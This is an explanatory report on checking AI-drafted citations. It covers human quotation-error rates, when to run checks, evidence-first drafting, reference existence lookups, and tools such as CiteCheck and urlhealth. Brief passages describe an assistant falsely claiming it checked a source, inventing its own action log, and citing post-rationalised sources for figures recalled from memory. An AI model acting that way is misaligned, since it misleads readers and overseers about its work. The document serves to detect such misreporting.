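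SourceCheckup also pairs claims with sources differently. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes an early version that put 1,200 questions to five models, split every response into statements and checked each statement against the model's sources, making more than 40,000 pairs. A statement passes if any source in the response supports it, even if the citation is misplaced, which Onweller and colleagues would count as a failure. SourceCheckup is therefore stricter about the response as a whole, because it checks every statement, but more lenient about citation placement. Because of these differences, its range can't confirm or contradict the 39% to 77%.

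### How often people misquote their sources

Citations that don't support the claim are also common in papers written without AI. Researchers who audit citations call these quotation errors, whether or not the author used quotation marks. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 such audits, with 32,074 quotations published between 1984 and 2022. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and found no improvement over that period.

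About half of the errors were major, which usually means the source doesn't support the claim at all. One paper claimed that people with Korsakoff's syndrome have an intact immediate memory span, but the sources it cited never mentioned the syndrome. A typical minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

*Quotation Errors in General Science Journals* (Smith and Cumberledge, 2020) found errors in 25% of 250 citations from journals including *Science* and *Nature*, a higher rate than the medical estimate. According to Times Higher Education, about half of these errors (12.9% of all citations) were statements that no outside source could have substantiated, such as a statement that a study used the same methods as an earlier paper. Another 8.5% of citations were unsubstantiated and 3.6% were partly unsubstantiated. Without the first group, the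 rate is about 12%, so much of the difference from the medical estimate could come from counting those statements as errors.

Surveying cited authors gives a similar result. Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, showed 2,648 researchers a real citation of their own work and asked whether the work supported the statement. The error rate was 16.6%, with no significant difference between disciplines. The researchers knew the source better than any auditor could, but those with a grievance may have been more willing to answer the survey.

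Checking that a cited work exists is not enough to show that the citation is correct. In these audits, which did not rely on an LLM judge, almost all of the cited works existed, but roughly one citation in six was still wrong.

This 17% isn't directly comparable with the 52% of GPT-5.4's pairs that failed, because the two rates have different denominators. The choice of denominator matters even among human audits. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, put the error rate at 25.4% from 28 studies. They later recalculated the rate from the same studies, allowing for papers that cite the same reference several times, and got 17.0%. Similarly, Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, found about 24 errors for every 100 references but 14.5 for every 100 quotations. Onweller and colleagues count sentences paired with links,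 including sentences that got their link from the backward rule, and no human audit uses that unit.

The audits mostly cover peer-reviewed and edited research articles, while the AI reports were first drafts. A fair comparison would need the error rate in people's first drafts, which these audits don't provide. The articles also cite mainly other papers, whereas the agents cite web pages.

Finally, the two kinds of study define errors differently. Many auditors count a secondary citation as wrong even when the cited paper repeats the claim accurately, and Baethge and Jergas put the share of these at 5.3%. Fact Check would pass such a citation because the page contains the claim. The human audits are stricter here, so applying the same rule to both would widen the gap, while removing the backward rule and the penalty for uncertainty would narrow it.

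The models can still be compared cautiously with humans. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 23% of its pairs, close enough to the human rate of 17% that the differences in method could explain the gap. About two thirds of GPT-5.4's recorded failures, and nearly three quarters of GPT-5 Mini's, would have to be artefacts of the test for those models to match the human rate. That is possible if the judge saw only the top of each page, but unlikely otherwise.

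## When to run the checks during drafting

The best model in Onweller and colleagues' test failed on 23% of its claim-citation pairs. At that rate, a section with ten cited claims would contain two or three bad citations on average. If failures are independent, only about 7% of such sections would contain none. A drafter can therefore expect nearly every section to need repairs, and the later the check runs, the more text may depend on a faulty claim by the time someone finds it.

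| When the check runs | What it catches | What it misses | Delay and cost | How far an error can spread first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a source may be cited | Fabricated and corrupted references, pages that don't open | Every fault in the claim, which doesn't exist yet | One lookup and one download per source | It stays out of the draft |
| While writing each sentence | Claims that go beyond the source | Uncited conclusions, later edits | One support check per pair, repeated after each rewrite | One sentence |
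| At the end of a section | Missing and misplaced citations, conclusions that no source supports | Later edits, copies of the error in other sections | One support check per pair, plus some rewriting | The section and anything based on it |
| On the final text | Late insertions, figures repeated in the abstract | Edits made after the check | One support check per pair, plus the most rewriting | The whole draft |

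The check before citing takes little work because it is done once per source rather than once per claim. Onweller and colleagues' program downloads each page once, however many sentences cite it. It retries failed requests up to five times, five seconds apart, so with the same settings a dead page would delay the drafter by about 25 seconds. *DUET* includes a check of this kind, a rule against citing a source that the agent did not successfully read.

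Checking each sentence during drafting catches an error before later text relies on it, but some of the checks go to text that is later cut or rewritten. If a draft has 80 claim-citation pairs and the writer rewrites each sentence twice, checking every version takes 240 support checks, compared with 80 for a single pass at the end. Checking sentences one at a time also misses errors in how they connect. One sentence may correctly report that nurses make more errors on long night shifts, and the next that a hospital lengthened its shifts. A third, "The hospital's error rate therefore rose," has no citation, so there is no pair to check. Someone who reads the whole section will notice that no source supports it.

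The final check is always necessary because it is the only one that covers the text readers will see. It is quick to run, but by then a wrong figure may need correcting in several places. Once an error is published, the author can no longer stop it from spreading. In ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, says that other papers already cite some of the fabricated references his team found. He wants publishers to check references automatically at submission, before peer review.

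The drafter should confirm that a source exists before citing it. Claims that other text will build on, such as numbers and statements of cause, are worth checking immediately, and the rest can wait until the end of the section. If the drafter has kept records of these checks, the final pass can skip any citation whose sentence, source and supporting passage haven't changed.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

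Cho (2026) writes in *The Illusion of Evidence* that many people now draft a paragraph and then ask an AI tool for citations to support it. Topaz blames this habit for some of the fabricated references in the literature. He says in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* that an author asserts a fact, asks for a citation, and sometimes gets an invented one.

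Citing afterwards doesn't always give worse citations, though. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) compared models that write the answer and its citations in one pass with models that add or check citations in a second pass. The four test sets were ALCE and LongBench-Cite (general questions over short and long documents), REASONS (sentences from scientific papers) and FEVER (short factual claims). Each set includes a list of the right citations. Precision is the share of a model's citations that are on the list, recall is the share of the list that the model found, and correctness is the harmonic mean of the two. Coverage is the share of the listed citations that appear in the response.

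The fairest comparison is between the two versions that used ordinary retrieval, because the more advanced methods also differed in other ways.

| Test set | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| LongBench-Cite | 16.7% | 9.3% | 57.7% | 78.0% |
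| REASONS | 28.2% | 27.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| FEVER | 76.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 75.4% |

Citing after writing gave higher coverage on all four datasets and lower correctness on three. On REASONS, the dataset closest to research writing, the differences were about one point. The trade-off was much larger for the advanced methods on FEVER, where citing while writing reached 94% correctness with 27% coverage, and citing afterwards reached 77% correctness with 74% coverage. But on ALCE, the advanced method that cited afterwards scored higher on both measures, so the trade-off is less consistent than the paper's abstract claims.

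Retrieval often mattered more than timing. On FEVER, retrieval raised correctness from 27% to 77% when citations were added during writing. Two librarians rated 100 outputs for each combination of method and test set. They found every claim properly backed in 78% of outputs with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. They also found a fabricated or out-of-collection citation in 37% and 41% of these outputs, respectively, so the citations need checking in either case.

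These results warrant some caution because all but one of the methods ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small, old model. It is also unclear what coverage measures, because the paper defines it in nearly the same words as recall, yet one method scored 88% on recall and 27% on coverage on the same set.

Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes work and citing while writing where precision matters most. A research draft needs precision, and their scores don't measure how often an unsupported claim stays in the text because its wording was already settled. A second pass is useful for finding citations that the first pass left out, but the AI shouldn't use it to justify claims it wrote from memory.

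### Drafting from the evidence

In evidence-first drafting, the writer has the passage before writing the claim. It takes four steps:

1. Fetch the source. Open the full text and confirm that it is the cited work.
2. Store the exact passage. A program should copy it from the document, because a model that retypes it may change it. The stored passage needs its location and enough of the surrounding text to show any restriction.
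3. Write the claim from the passage. Each number, population and degree of certainty in the sentence should come from the stored text. If the sentence needs another detail, the writer goes back for another passage.
4. Attach both the reference and the passage to the sentence, so that they move with it when someone rearranges the draft.

Suppose again that the invented nursing study found the 23% only for night shifts longer than twelve hours. A writer is more likely to notice that restriction when starting from the passage than when searching for a remembered number.

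A stored passage can be accurate but unrepresentative, and the writer may have chosen it because it agreed with a claim already in mind. Storing it also doesn't show whether other papers found the opposite. And a model can have the right passage in its input and still answer from memory, as Abbas and colleagues showed. The finished sentence therefore still needs a support check, but the check is quicker because the verifier doesn't have to search for the evidence.

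### Exact quotations and incomplete support

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can supply the evidence passage themselves. They gave 14 models sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and asked 222 questions written to be answerable from those guidelines. The models had to answer in two or three short sentences and follow each claim with a short, exact quotation from a named section.

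Every claim then went through three tests. The first checked whether it had a citation. In the second, a program checked whether a quotation given for the claim appeared in the named section. The program matched text but ignored differences such as capitalization, spacing and quotation mark style, and it allowed an ellipsis if the fragments on either side appeared in the right order. In the third, an LLM judge saw only the question, the claim and its quotations, and decided whether the quotations supported every point of the claim.

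| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | After a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
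| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims, and 645 of them had an exact quotation. The judge found that the quotations fully supported 244 of those claims, partially supported 399 and did not support two. A program that only checked whether each quotation appeared in the source would have passed 401 claims that their quotations did not fully support.

Most of the shortfalls came from details that the quotation didn't contain. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation mentioned the dose and the purpose, but not the week. Longer claims did worse because they contain more details to support. Opus 5's support rate was 59% for claims under 25 words and 28% for those of 35 words or more. Length doesn't fully explain the shortfalls, because GPT-5.4's rates were 81% and 72%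 in the same ranges.

The missing evidence was often in the sections the model had been given. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search those sections, it found text for 316 of the 345 Opus 5 claims with an unsupported detail. This raised the rate from 37.1% to 85.1%. The higher figure is less certain because the same model found the text and judged it sufficient, while the program confirmed only that the text was in the source.

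The instructions also affect how often quotations support claims. Opus 5's support rate rose from 37% to 54% when the prompt called for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes" instead of a short one. Some of that gain could be chance, since two repeat runs with the original prompt gave 43%. Across all models, the support rate for claims with exact quotations rose by an average of 11 points, and the quotations grew by about a quarter. A drafting prompt should therefore call for complete evidence and short sentences.

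The test was close to a best case because the supplied text contained known answers to the questions. But the prompt told the models to write each claim before adding its quotation, so the figures don't measure how well evidence-first drafting would work.

### Interfaces that return the cited passage

Some interfaces record the cited passage automatically. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes one such feature of its API. The developer sends the documents with the question and turns citations on. The system splits plain text and PDFs into sentences and returns the model's answer in pieces, each of which can include the cited text, the document's number and the text's location. If a document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", a statement about the sky would have the character range 20 to 36, where counting starts at zero and the end number is the position just after the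 last character.

The interface returns character positions only for plain text. For PDFs it returns a range of pages, and it can't cite scanned pages without extractable text. Developers who need finer or coarser units can split a document into their own blocks, and the interface then returns block numbers.

The model outputs each citation in a fixed format, and software converts it into the quoted text and its location. This should prevent misquotation, because the model doesn't have to retype the passage. In a separate tutorial, Anthropic says the feature won't cite documents or locations the developer didn't supply, and that in Anthropic's tests the feature had better precision and recall than asking for citations in a prompt.

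This guarantees that the cited passage exists, but not that it supports the claim. Onweller and colleagues point out that such features generate citations but don't evaluate them. Citing by sentence can also leave out a restriction. If the nursing paper says, "The following results concern shifts longer than twelve hours," and gives the 23% in the next sentence, a citation of the second sentence alone would be exact but misleading. Some statements also get no citation. Anthropic warns that a request for only structured data may return few or no citations, and tells developers to check for missing ones.

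Character positions sometimes refer to the answer rather than the source. In AWS's *AgenticRetrieveCitation*, the documentation for a similar Amazon feature, they mark the part of the answer that a search result supports. A complete record needs the location in both the draft and the source. It also needs a stored copy of the source text, because characters 20 to 36 may be different words after the publisher updates the page.

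### What a log of actions proves

An assistant that searches and opens pages can leave a log of what it did. The log is good evidence only if the software that runs the tools writes it. If the model writes its own log, it could invent an entry just as it could invent a reference.

A fetch log shows that the assistant opened a URL at a certain time, and the stored response shows whether it received the article or something else, such as a login page. Even if it received the article, the log doesn't show that the assistant understood or used it.

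If the assistant writes "I checked this against the paper" but a complete log has no record of it opening the paper, the statement is false. A program can catch this at once by comparing the statement with the log, without judging the claim itself. The program has to account for every way the text could have reached the model, including files the user uploaded and copies saved earlier, or it will flag true statements. It also has to check that the text reached the model before the statement was made, since a later fetch doesn't make the statement true.

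A quotation also reports an action, because it tells the reader that the writer copied the words. That report can be wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' matching test, the prompt told the models to copy exactly, but 31% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations and 34% of GPT-4.1 mini's failed to match the section they named. The failure rate for Claude Opus 5 was close to zero. Some of the failed quotations may have been paraphrases or lines from another section rather than inventions.

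The order of events can reveal that a claim came from the assistant's memory. Suppose the assistant searches for "night shift nurses 23% more medication errors" before that figure has appeared in any source it was given or has opened. The figure came from memory and the search was for a page to match it, so the citation is probably post-rationalised and the page is worth reading more closely.

### Why every edit reopens the check

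A support verdict applies only to the wording that was checked. Changing "is associated with" to "causes", or deleting "in patients over 65", can make a supported claim unsupported. Merging two sentences may leave a citation attached to a fact from the other source. These edits don't change the reference list, so repeating the existence check would not reveal the errors.

Editing can also introduce a new reference. Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, routinely used AI tools to polish the grammar and formatting of his papers. Bove reports in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (2026) that one of these tools inserted a fabricated source into a manuscript without his noticing, and the journal asked about it a few weeks after he submitted the paper. CBS News adds that the reference had passed several layers of peer review before an editor caught it. It's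 unclear from either account whether Topaz had checked his references before he ran the tool, but a check at that point couldn't have caught the fabricated source because the tool hadn't added it yet.

A program can easily catch this kind of insertion by comparing the reference lists from before and after the polish. Any new entry has to go through the existence check and the support check. The program can also compare the sentences and mark each changed one as unchecked. Marking every change is safer than having the program try to recognise harmless edits, because it may misjudge the deletion of a single word.

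The last check can also cause trouble if it uses the wrong tool. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* quotes a journal's editor-in-chief, who said that the last two authors to edit a paper with fake references had used ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes, and that this "has caused issues". It is unclear from his account whether ChatGPT added the fake references or only failed to notice them. Either way, asking a chatbot to check references doesn't replace looking each one up in a database.

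### A record for one claim

The record should let another person repeat the check without asking the drafter. Here is an example record for the invented nursing study, covering the original sentence and a later edit.

| Field | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Nurses on night shifts longer than twelve hours make 23% more medication errors than nurses on day shifts. | Nurses on night shifts make 23% more medication errors than nurses on day shifts. |
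| Source | Halvorsen and Reyes (2019), full text, stored copy 14 | The same copy |
| Existence check | Title, authors, journal and year match the database record | Unchanged |
| Passage | "On night shifts longer than twelve hours, medication errors were 23% more frequent than on day shifts." | The same passage |
| Location | Characters 18,204 to 18,306 | The same location |
| Time written | 3 March, 10:14 | 9 March, 16:40 |
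| Time checked | 3 March, 10:16 | 9 March, 16:52 |
| Verifier | LLM judge, confirmed by the author | LLM judge, confirmed by the author |
| Verdict | Supported | Partially supported: the edit removed the restriction to long shifts |

Version 2 had no valid verdict for twelve minutes on 9 March, and the drafting tool should have shown it as unchecked during that time. If the tool had stored the verdict with the citation instead of the sentence, it would have marked the new wording "supported" based on the check of the old wording.

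## Checking that a cited work exists and is described correctly

A program can do most of an existence check in seconds. The steps run in this order:

1. Parse the reference. Split it into authors, title, venue, year and identifier, such as a DOI, a PubMed number or a preprint number. A title that runs into the journal's name will find nothing later.
2. Resolve the identifier. Fetch the record it leads to and compare that record's title and authors with the draft.
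3. Search for the title in several databases, unless the identifier has already led to the right work. Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar cover most fields, and specialist indexes such as PubMed add to them. If they all fail, search the web. A search result that shows only other papers citing the title doesn't count, because false references can acquire such entries too.
4. Compare the authors, venue and year with the record. This means every author, not only the first. If the work came out both as a preprint and in a journal, the details should all come from the same version.
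5. Decide.

| What the lookup finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One record that agrees with the reference on every detail | Pass |
| A record of the cited work, but with some different details that no other version explains | Corrupted reference |
| A record of the cited work, but the draft's identifier leads elsewhere | Corrupted reference |
| An identifier that leads elsewhere, and no record of the title | Not found; fabricated once a wider search also fails |
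| No identifier and no record of the title | Not found; fabricated once a wider search also fails |

### Why a working identifier is not enough

GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It confirmed 100 false references in 53 papers, each of which had passed review by three to five experts. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) assigned each reference a primary and a secondary type of failure by hand.

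| Type of failure | What is wrong | Primary | Secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Every detail is invented | 66 | 1 |
| Partial attribute corruption | Real and invented details are mixed | 27 | 3 |
| Identifier hijacking | The identifier belongs to another paper | 4 | 29 |
| Placeholder hallucination | Template text remains, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 | 4 |
| Semantic hallucination | The title suits the field but no such work exists | 1 | 63 |

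Ansari reports that all 100 references combined several faults. That figure deserves little weight because a single coder assigned two types to every reference, which guaranteed the result. The most common secondary type also means only that an invented title sounds plausible, which is true of any convincing fabrication.

The count of hijacked identifiers is more informative. Adding the two columns suggests that about a third of the references had a real identifier that belonged to another paper. Anyone who clicked the link would have seen a genuine article and noticed the error only by comparing its title and authors with the reference.

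Some of the 100 references are corrupted rather than fabricated. One cites a real paper on multistep reasoning but leaves out two authors, adds another, and gives the wrong conference and year. A title search finds the paper, but the errors appear only in the fourth step.

### Which details give a false reference away

*Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker on the AtomGPT website with the same 100 references. The checker finds the closest papers in Semantic Scholar and scores each match out of 100, with the title worth 60% of the score, the authors 25% and the venue 15%. A score of 80 or more means "verified", and a score below 60 means "likely hallucinated". The checker labelled 66 of the references likely hallucinated, 28 partial matches and 6 verified.

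Most of the false references were recognizable by their listed authors. Among the 28 partial matches, title similarity averaged 94 out of 100, but author similarity averaged only 8. A checker that compared only titles would have passed most of these matches.

Even when the score includes authors, a reference can pass with most of them wrong. Suppose a reference has the right title and venue, but only one of its five authors is correct. It scores 60 + 5 + 15 = 80 and passes as verified. This is realistic because models often get a paper's first author right and make up the rest. The year doesn't affect the score.

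*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a reference fails if its title, authors, identifier, venue or year doesn't match the record. The rule allows for variations in how names appear, and for changes of venue and year between a preprint and its published version. It would catch the invented co-authors. But it has only two verdicts, so a real paper cited with the wrong year gets the same verdict as a paper that doesn't exist, and the drafter can't tell which references need only a small correction.

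### An invented reference, step by step

One of the 100 NeurIPS references attributes "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL: A single transformer for all tasks" to Alex Wang, Rishi Bommasani, Dan Hendrycks, Daniel Song and Zhilin Zhang, and gives a date of 2021 and an arXiv number.

Parsing the citation gives five authors, a title, a year and an identifier. The identifier resolves, so a link check would pass the citation, but the identifier leads to a paper with a completely different title and different authors.

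The next step is to search for the title. GPTZero's software had searched Google Scholar, PubMed, arXiv, Crossref and the wider web but could not verify the reference, and a person then reviewed the result. There is therefore no record to check the authors and venue against. The year matches the paper with that arXiv identifier, but this is not evidence for the reference, because arXiv identifiers begin with the year and month of submission.

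The verdict is therefore "fabricated". If the title search had found the paper under a different arXiv number, the reference would only have been corrupted, and replacing the number would have fixed it.

### Why one database is not enough

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, show how much database coverage varies. While building a test set from real publications, they looked up 247 AI papers in DBLP, a computer science index, and found 87% of them. DBLP had only 9% of 250 quantum computing papers, most of which had appeared in physics journals. They found matches in PubMed for 59% of 250 items from ten major medical journals, even though they searched by DOI.

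A checker that relied on PubMed alone would have reported about 100 of those 250 medical items as missing. Shi and colleagues also warn that using too few databases leads to false alarms.

### CiteCheck

*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole procedure. The program parses the reference with fixed rules, or with a language model if the rules fail. It can search arXiv first if the reference appears to be an arXiv preprint, then searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. If none of them returns a reliable match, a language model searches the web.

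The program accepts or rejects a candidate mainly by the similarity of the titles:

similarity = (1 − edits ÷ length of the longer title) × 100

Here "edits" is the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other. "Medication errors on night shifts" has 33 characters and is five edits away from "Medication errors on day shifts", so the two titles score 85 even though they would belong to different studies. A high score therefore means only that the paper is worth comparing with the citation.

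A language model then compares the reference with the candidate's record and scores their agreement from 0 to 10. This is very different from asking a chatbot whether a reference is real, because the model has both texts in its input and doesn't have to recall the paper. Two thresholds turn the score into a verdict:

- 7.25 or more is an exact match.
- From 1.25 up to 7.25 is a minor fault, meaning a real work with some wrong details.
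- Below 1.25 is a major fault, meaning that no real work matches the reference.

The lower threshold looks too lenient for general use. The model's instructions reserve scores of 2 and 3 for references that describe a different paper or are heavily corrupted, but the program labels those scores as minor faults. Khajavi and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on 190 sample references, in which the major faults were entirely made-up references. In a real draft, it would be safer for a person to check any reference that scores below 4.

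A second model call checks for hijacked identifiers when an arXiv number or a web search leads to a real paper whose title is unlike the one in the draft. Its prompt includes the warning that a matching link doesn't make a reference correct.

To test the program, the researchers took 982 real physics references and left 356 unchanged. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, alter a few details in 300 and rewrite 326 as papers that don't exist. They used 190 of the 982 to set the thresholds and tested the program on the other 792. The scores for each class below are F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate into one number out of 100.

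| Method | Exact match | Minor fault | Major fault | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteCheck | 86.1 | 81.7 | 98.3 | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and 27 examples | 77.8 | 76.6 | 94.3 | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search | 77.5 | 74.3 | 91.6 | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 from memory | 65.7 | 58.2 | 82.1 | 70.1% |

CiteCheck gave about 88 wrong verdicts, mostly by confusing exact matches with minor faults. Invented papers are easy to recognise once a search has failed or returned a clearly different work, but it's harder to decide whether a small difference is an error or an acceptable variation.

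Removing either fallback lowered the share of correct verdicts, to 84.9% without the second model call and to 82.9% without the web search.

CiteCheck may have beaten Claude with web search partly because the researchers tuned its thresholds on data similar to the test set but did not do the same for its competitors. The test also favoured database lookups, since 85% of the original references were on arXiv, and one model generated all the faults on request.

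The test also shows that a search result alone is weak evidence that a cited work exists. Of the 982 references, 326 were invented, but the search stage returned no results for only 195. It therefore returned a real publication for at least 131 invented papers, and a program that treated any result as a pass would have accepted all of them.

The search stage took an average of 8.7 seconds per reference, so a list of 40 would take about six minutes if the program handled them one at a time. Invented papers took about twice as long as correct references because the program searched more sources before stopping.

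### Reference entries written by search-enabled models

In their main experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch measured which details models with web search get wrong when writing entries in BibTeX, a file format in which many scientists store references. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each of 931 real papers and asked for the full entry. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct.

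| Detail | All papers | Highly cited papers, 2010–2022 | Papers from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author's surname | 91.1% | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Year | 88.3% | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| Venue | 87.6% | 97.4% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 83.3% | 89.8% | 57.2% |
| Title | 80.6% | 90.6% | 71.6% |
| Pages | 77.5% | 93.2% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 75.5% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Issue number | 72.0% | 74.1% | 59.3% |

The author figures overstate the models' accuracy, because the prompt had already supplied the first author. When the researchers required every surname to match, overall accuracy fell to about 80%. The title figures, if anything, understate accuracy, since most of the failures were small differences in form.

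Missing details made up 10.1% of the total, invented details 1.8%, and details from another paper 1.0%. This is fairly good news for a drafter, because a gap is easier to see than a wrong number.

The models searched the web for more than 97% of the recent papers but still did badly on them. Rao and Callison-Burch say a model often finds the right paper and then writes the entry from memory instead of copying the record. They couldn't observe this directly, because the companies don't reveal which details came from a retrieved page. But the sharp drop in accuracy for recent papers, which the models can't have memorised, is consistent with their explanation.

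An invented reference has several faults at once, but a reference to a real paper often has a single wrong detail. Of the 1,372 entries with a fault, 65% had only one or two wrong details, and just 14 took three or more details from another paper. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest checking the author, venue and year to detect an entry for the wrong paper. That quick test would miss most of the isolated errors, which were far more common in their data than entries for the wrong paper.

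### Copying the record instead of writing it

As a remedy, Rao and Callison-Burch tested clibib, a program that fetches a ready-made entry from bibliographic databases, so no model writes any part of the entry. They tested it in two arrangements.

In the one-stage setup, GPT-5 and Claude could call clibib while they searched the web and wrote the entry. Their combined accuracy rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but 4.8% of the details that had been right became wrong.

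In the two-stage arrangement, each model first wrote its entry as before. A program then fetched the database record and confirmed that the titles were similar, and the model revised its entry against the record. Accuracy across all three models rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, and the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Only 0.8% of the details that had been correct became wrong.

Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the gain to separating searching from revising. That is plausible, but the comparison may be uneven, because the two-stage lookup seems to have used the web address or DOI from the test set's own data, whereas the model in the one-stage version had to find it. A drafter with a wrong DOI would not be given the correct one, and might see a smaller gain.

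The comparison may also be circular, because the correct answers came partly from the same server that clibib uses. The researchers repeated the comparison on the three fields where they had cross-checked the answers against DBLP or PubMed. The gain was slightly larger there, 9.8 points instead of 8.0, so the shared source probably doesn't explain the gain.

For everyday drafting, these results support Topaz and colleagues' suggestion to copy the whole bibliographic record from the lookup once it has found the right work.

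### Web addresses

A draft may also cite web pages that are not in any scholarly database. For *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Callison-Burch and Eric Wong requested every web address that ten systems had cited in answers to 100 research questions. If an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. An archived copy meant that the page had once existed but was no longer online. If there was no copy, they counted the address as invented.

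| System | Addresses | Dead pages | Probably never existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 0.0% | 5.4% |

Across the ten systems, between 3.0% and 13.3% of addresses had probably never existed. Newer models have replaced these systems, so the figures are a poor guide to current rates.

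The researchers conclude that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% against 4.8%). But they tested only two such agents, and almost three quarters of the addresses came from Google's. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than most of the ordinary search models, so the result reflects Google's agent more than deep research in general.

The researchers also describe their rates of invented addresses as lower bounds, which seems too confident. If the archive never copied a real page and the page later disappeared, the test counts its address as invented, which raises the rate. The test can also miss invented addresses, for example when the archive has stored a site's error page as if it were content. An address with no archived copy is suspicious, but a model didn't necessarily make it up.

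A page may still exist when a link check returns an error. Many academic publishers block automated requests with the error code 403. When the researchers opened a sample of unclear addresses in a real browser, 99.7% of those with a 403 error were live or blocked. Of the addresses where the connection had failed, 48% were dead. A program should therefore pass a 403 error to a person instead of reporting a dead link.

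The same team built a tool called urlhealth, which tests an address and looks it up in the archive. They let three models use it to check and replace their own links while answering 435 questions. The share of failing addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These figures cover only confirmed failures. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the addresses the models proposed, usually because of blocks, paywalls or timeouts. If about one in nine of those were dead, as in the browser test, the failure rate would rise by roughly one or two percentage points, which is more than the rate the tool confirmed.

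The tool also works only if the model acts on its results. In an early trial, the much smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the model's final links were bad. A program that deletes or blocks flagged links would avoid this problem. Someone still has to compare any replacement page with the reference and the claim.

### Works that lookups handle badly

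The best-documented weakness of citation checking is with very recent papers. In the one-stage test, clibib found no record in 14.7% of lookups for papers from 2025 and 2026, and 10.6% for highly cited papers. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those from 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026, though both groups came out after its training data ended. This is probably because search engines and databases hadn't yet indexed the newer papers. For a paper a few weeks old, the journal's or preprint server's own page is better evidence than a general index, and a failed lookup is worth repeating later.

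There is much less evidence on books, grey literature (reports and papers issued outside commercial publishing) and non-English works. Only 40 of CiteCheck's 982 references were not research papers, and Rao and Callison-Burch tested only English-language journals and conferences. Neither study gives separate error rates for these works, so the accuracy figures above may not apply to them.

Books often have no DOI, so an ISBN or a national library's catalogue is a better starting point. A new edition can change the year, the publisher and even the authors, so the checker has to compare the citation with the edition that the drafter used. The catalogue may list only the book, in which case the checker has to look for a cited chapter in the table of contents.

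The only record of a grey literature report may be on the issuing organisation's website. If the organisation has moved or deleted the report, an archived copy can show that it existed.

Title matching can fail for non-English works. A draft may give a translated title while the database has the original, and the two can share almost no characters. Names transliterated from other alphabets can also have several accepted spellings. The checker should search for the original title, preferably in an index from the country of publication, before treating a failed lookup as evidence that the work doesn't exist.

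## False alarms and what a flag means

A verifier can miss a faulty reference, which lowers its detection rate, or flag a sound one, which raises its false-positive rate. Neither rate is very informative without the other. In one test, the small open model Qwen3-14B flagged 99.0% of the faulty references, as many as the best verifier. But it also flagged 97.9% of the sound ones, so its flags barely helped distinguish faulty references from sound ones.

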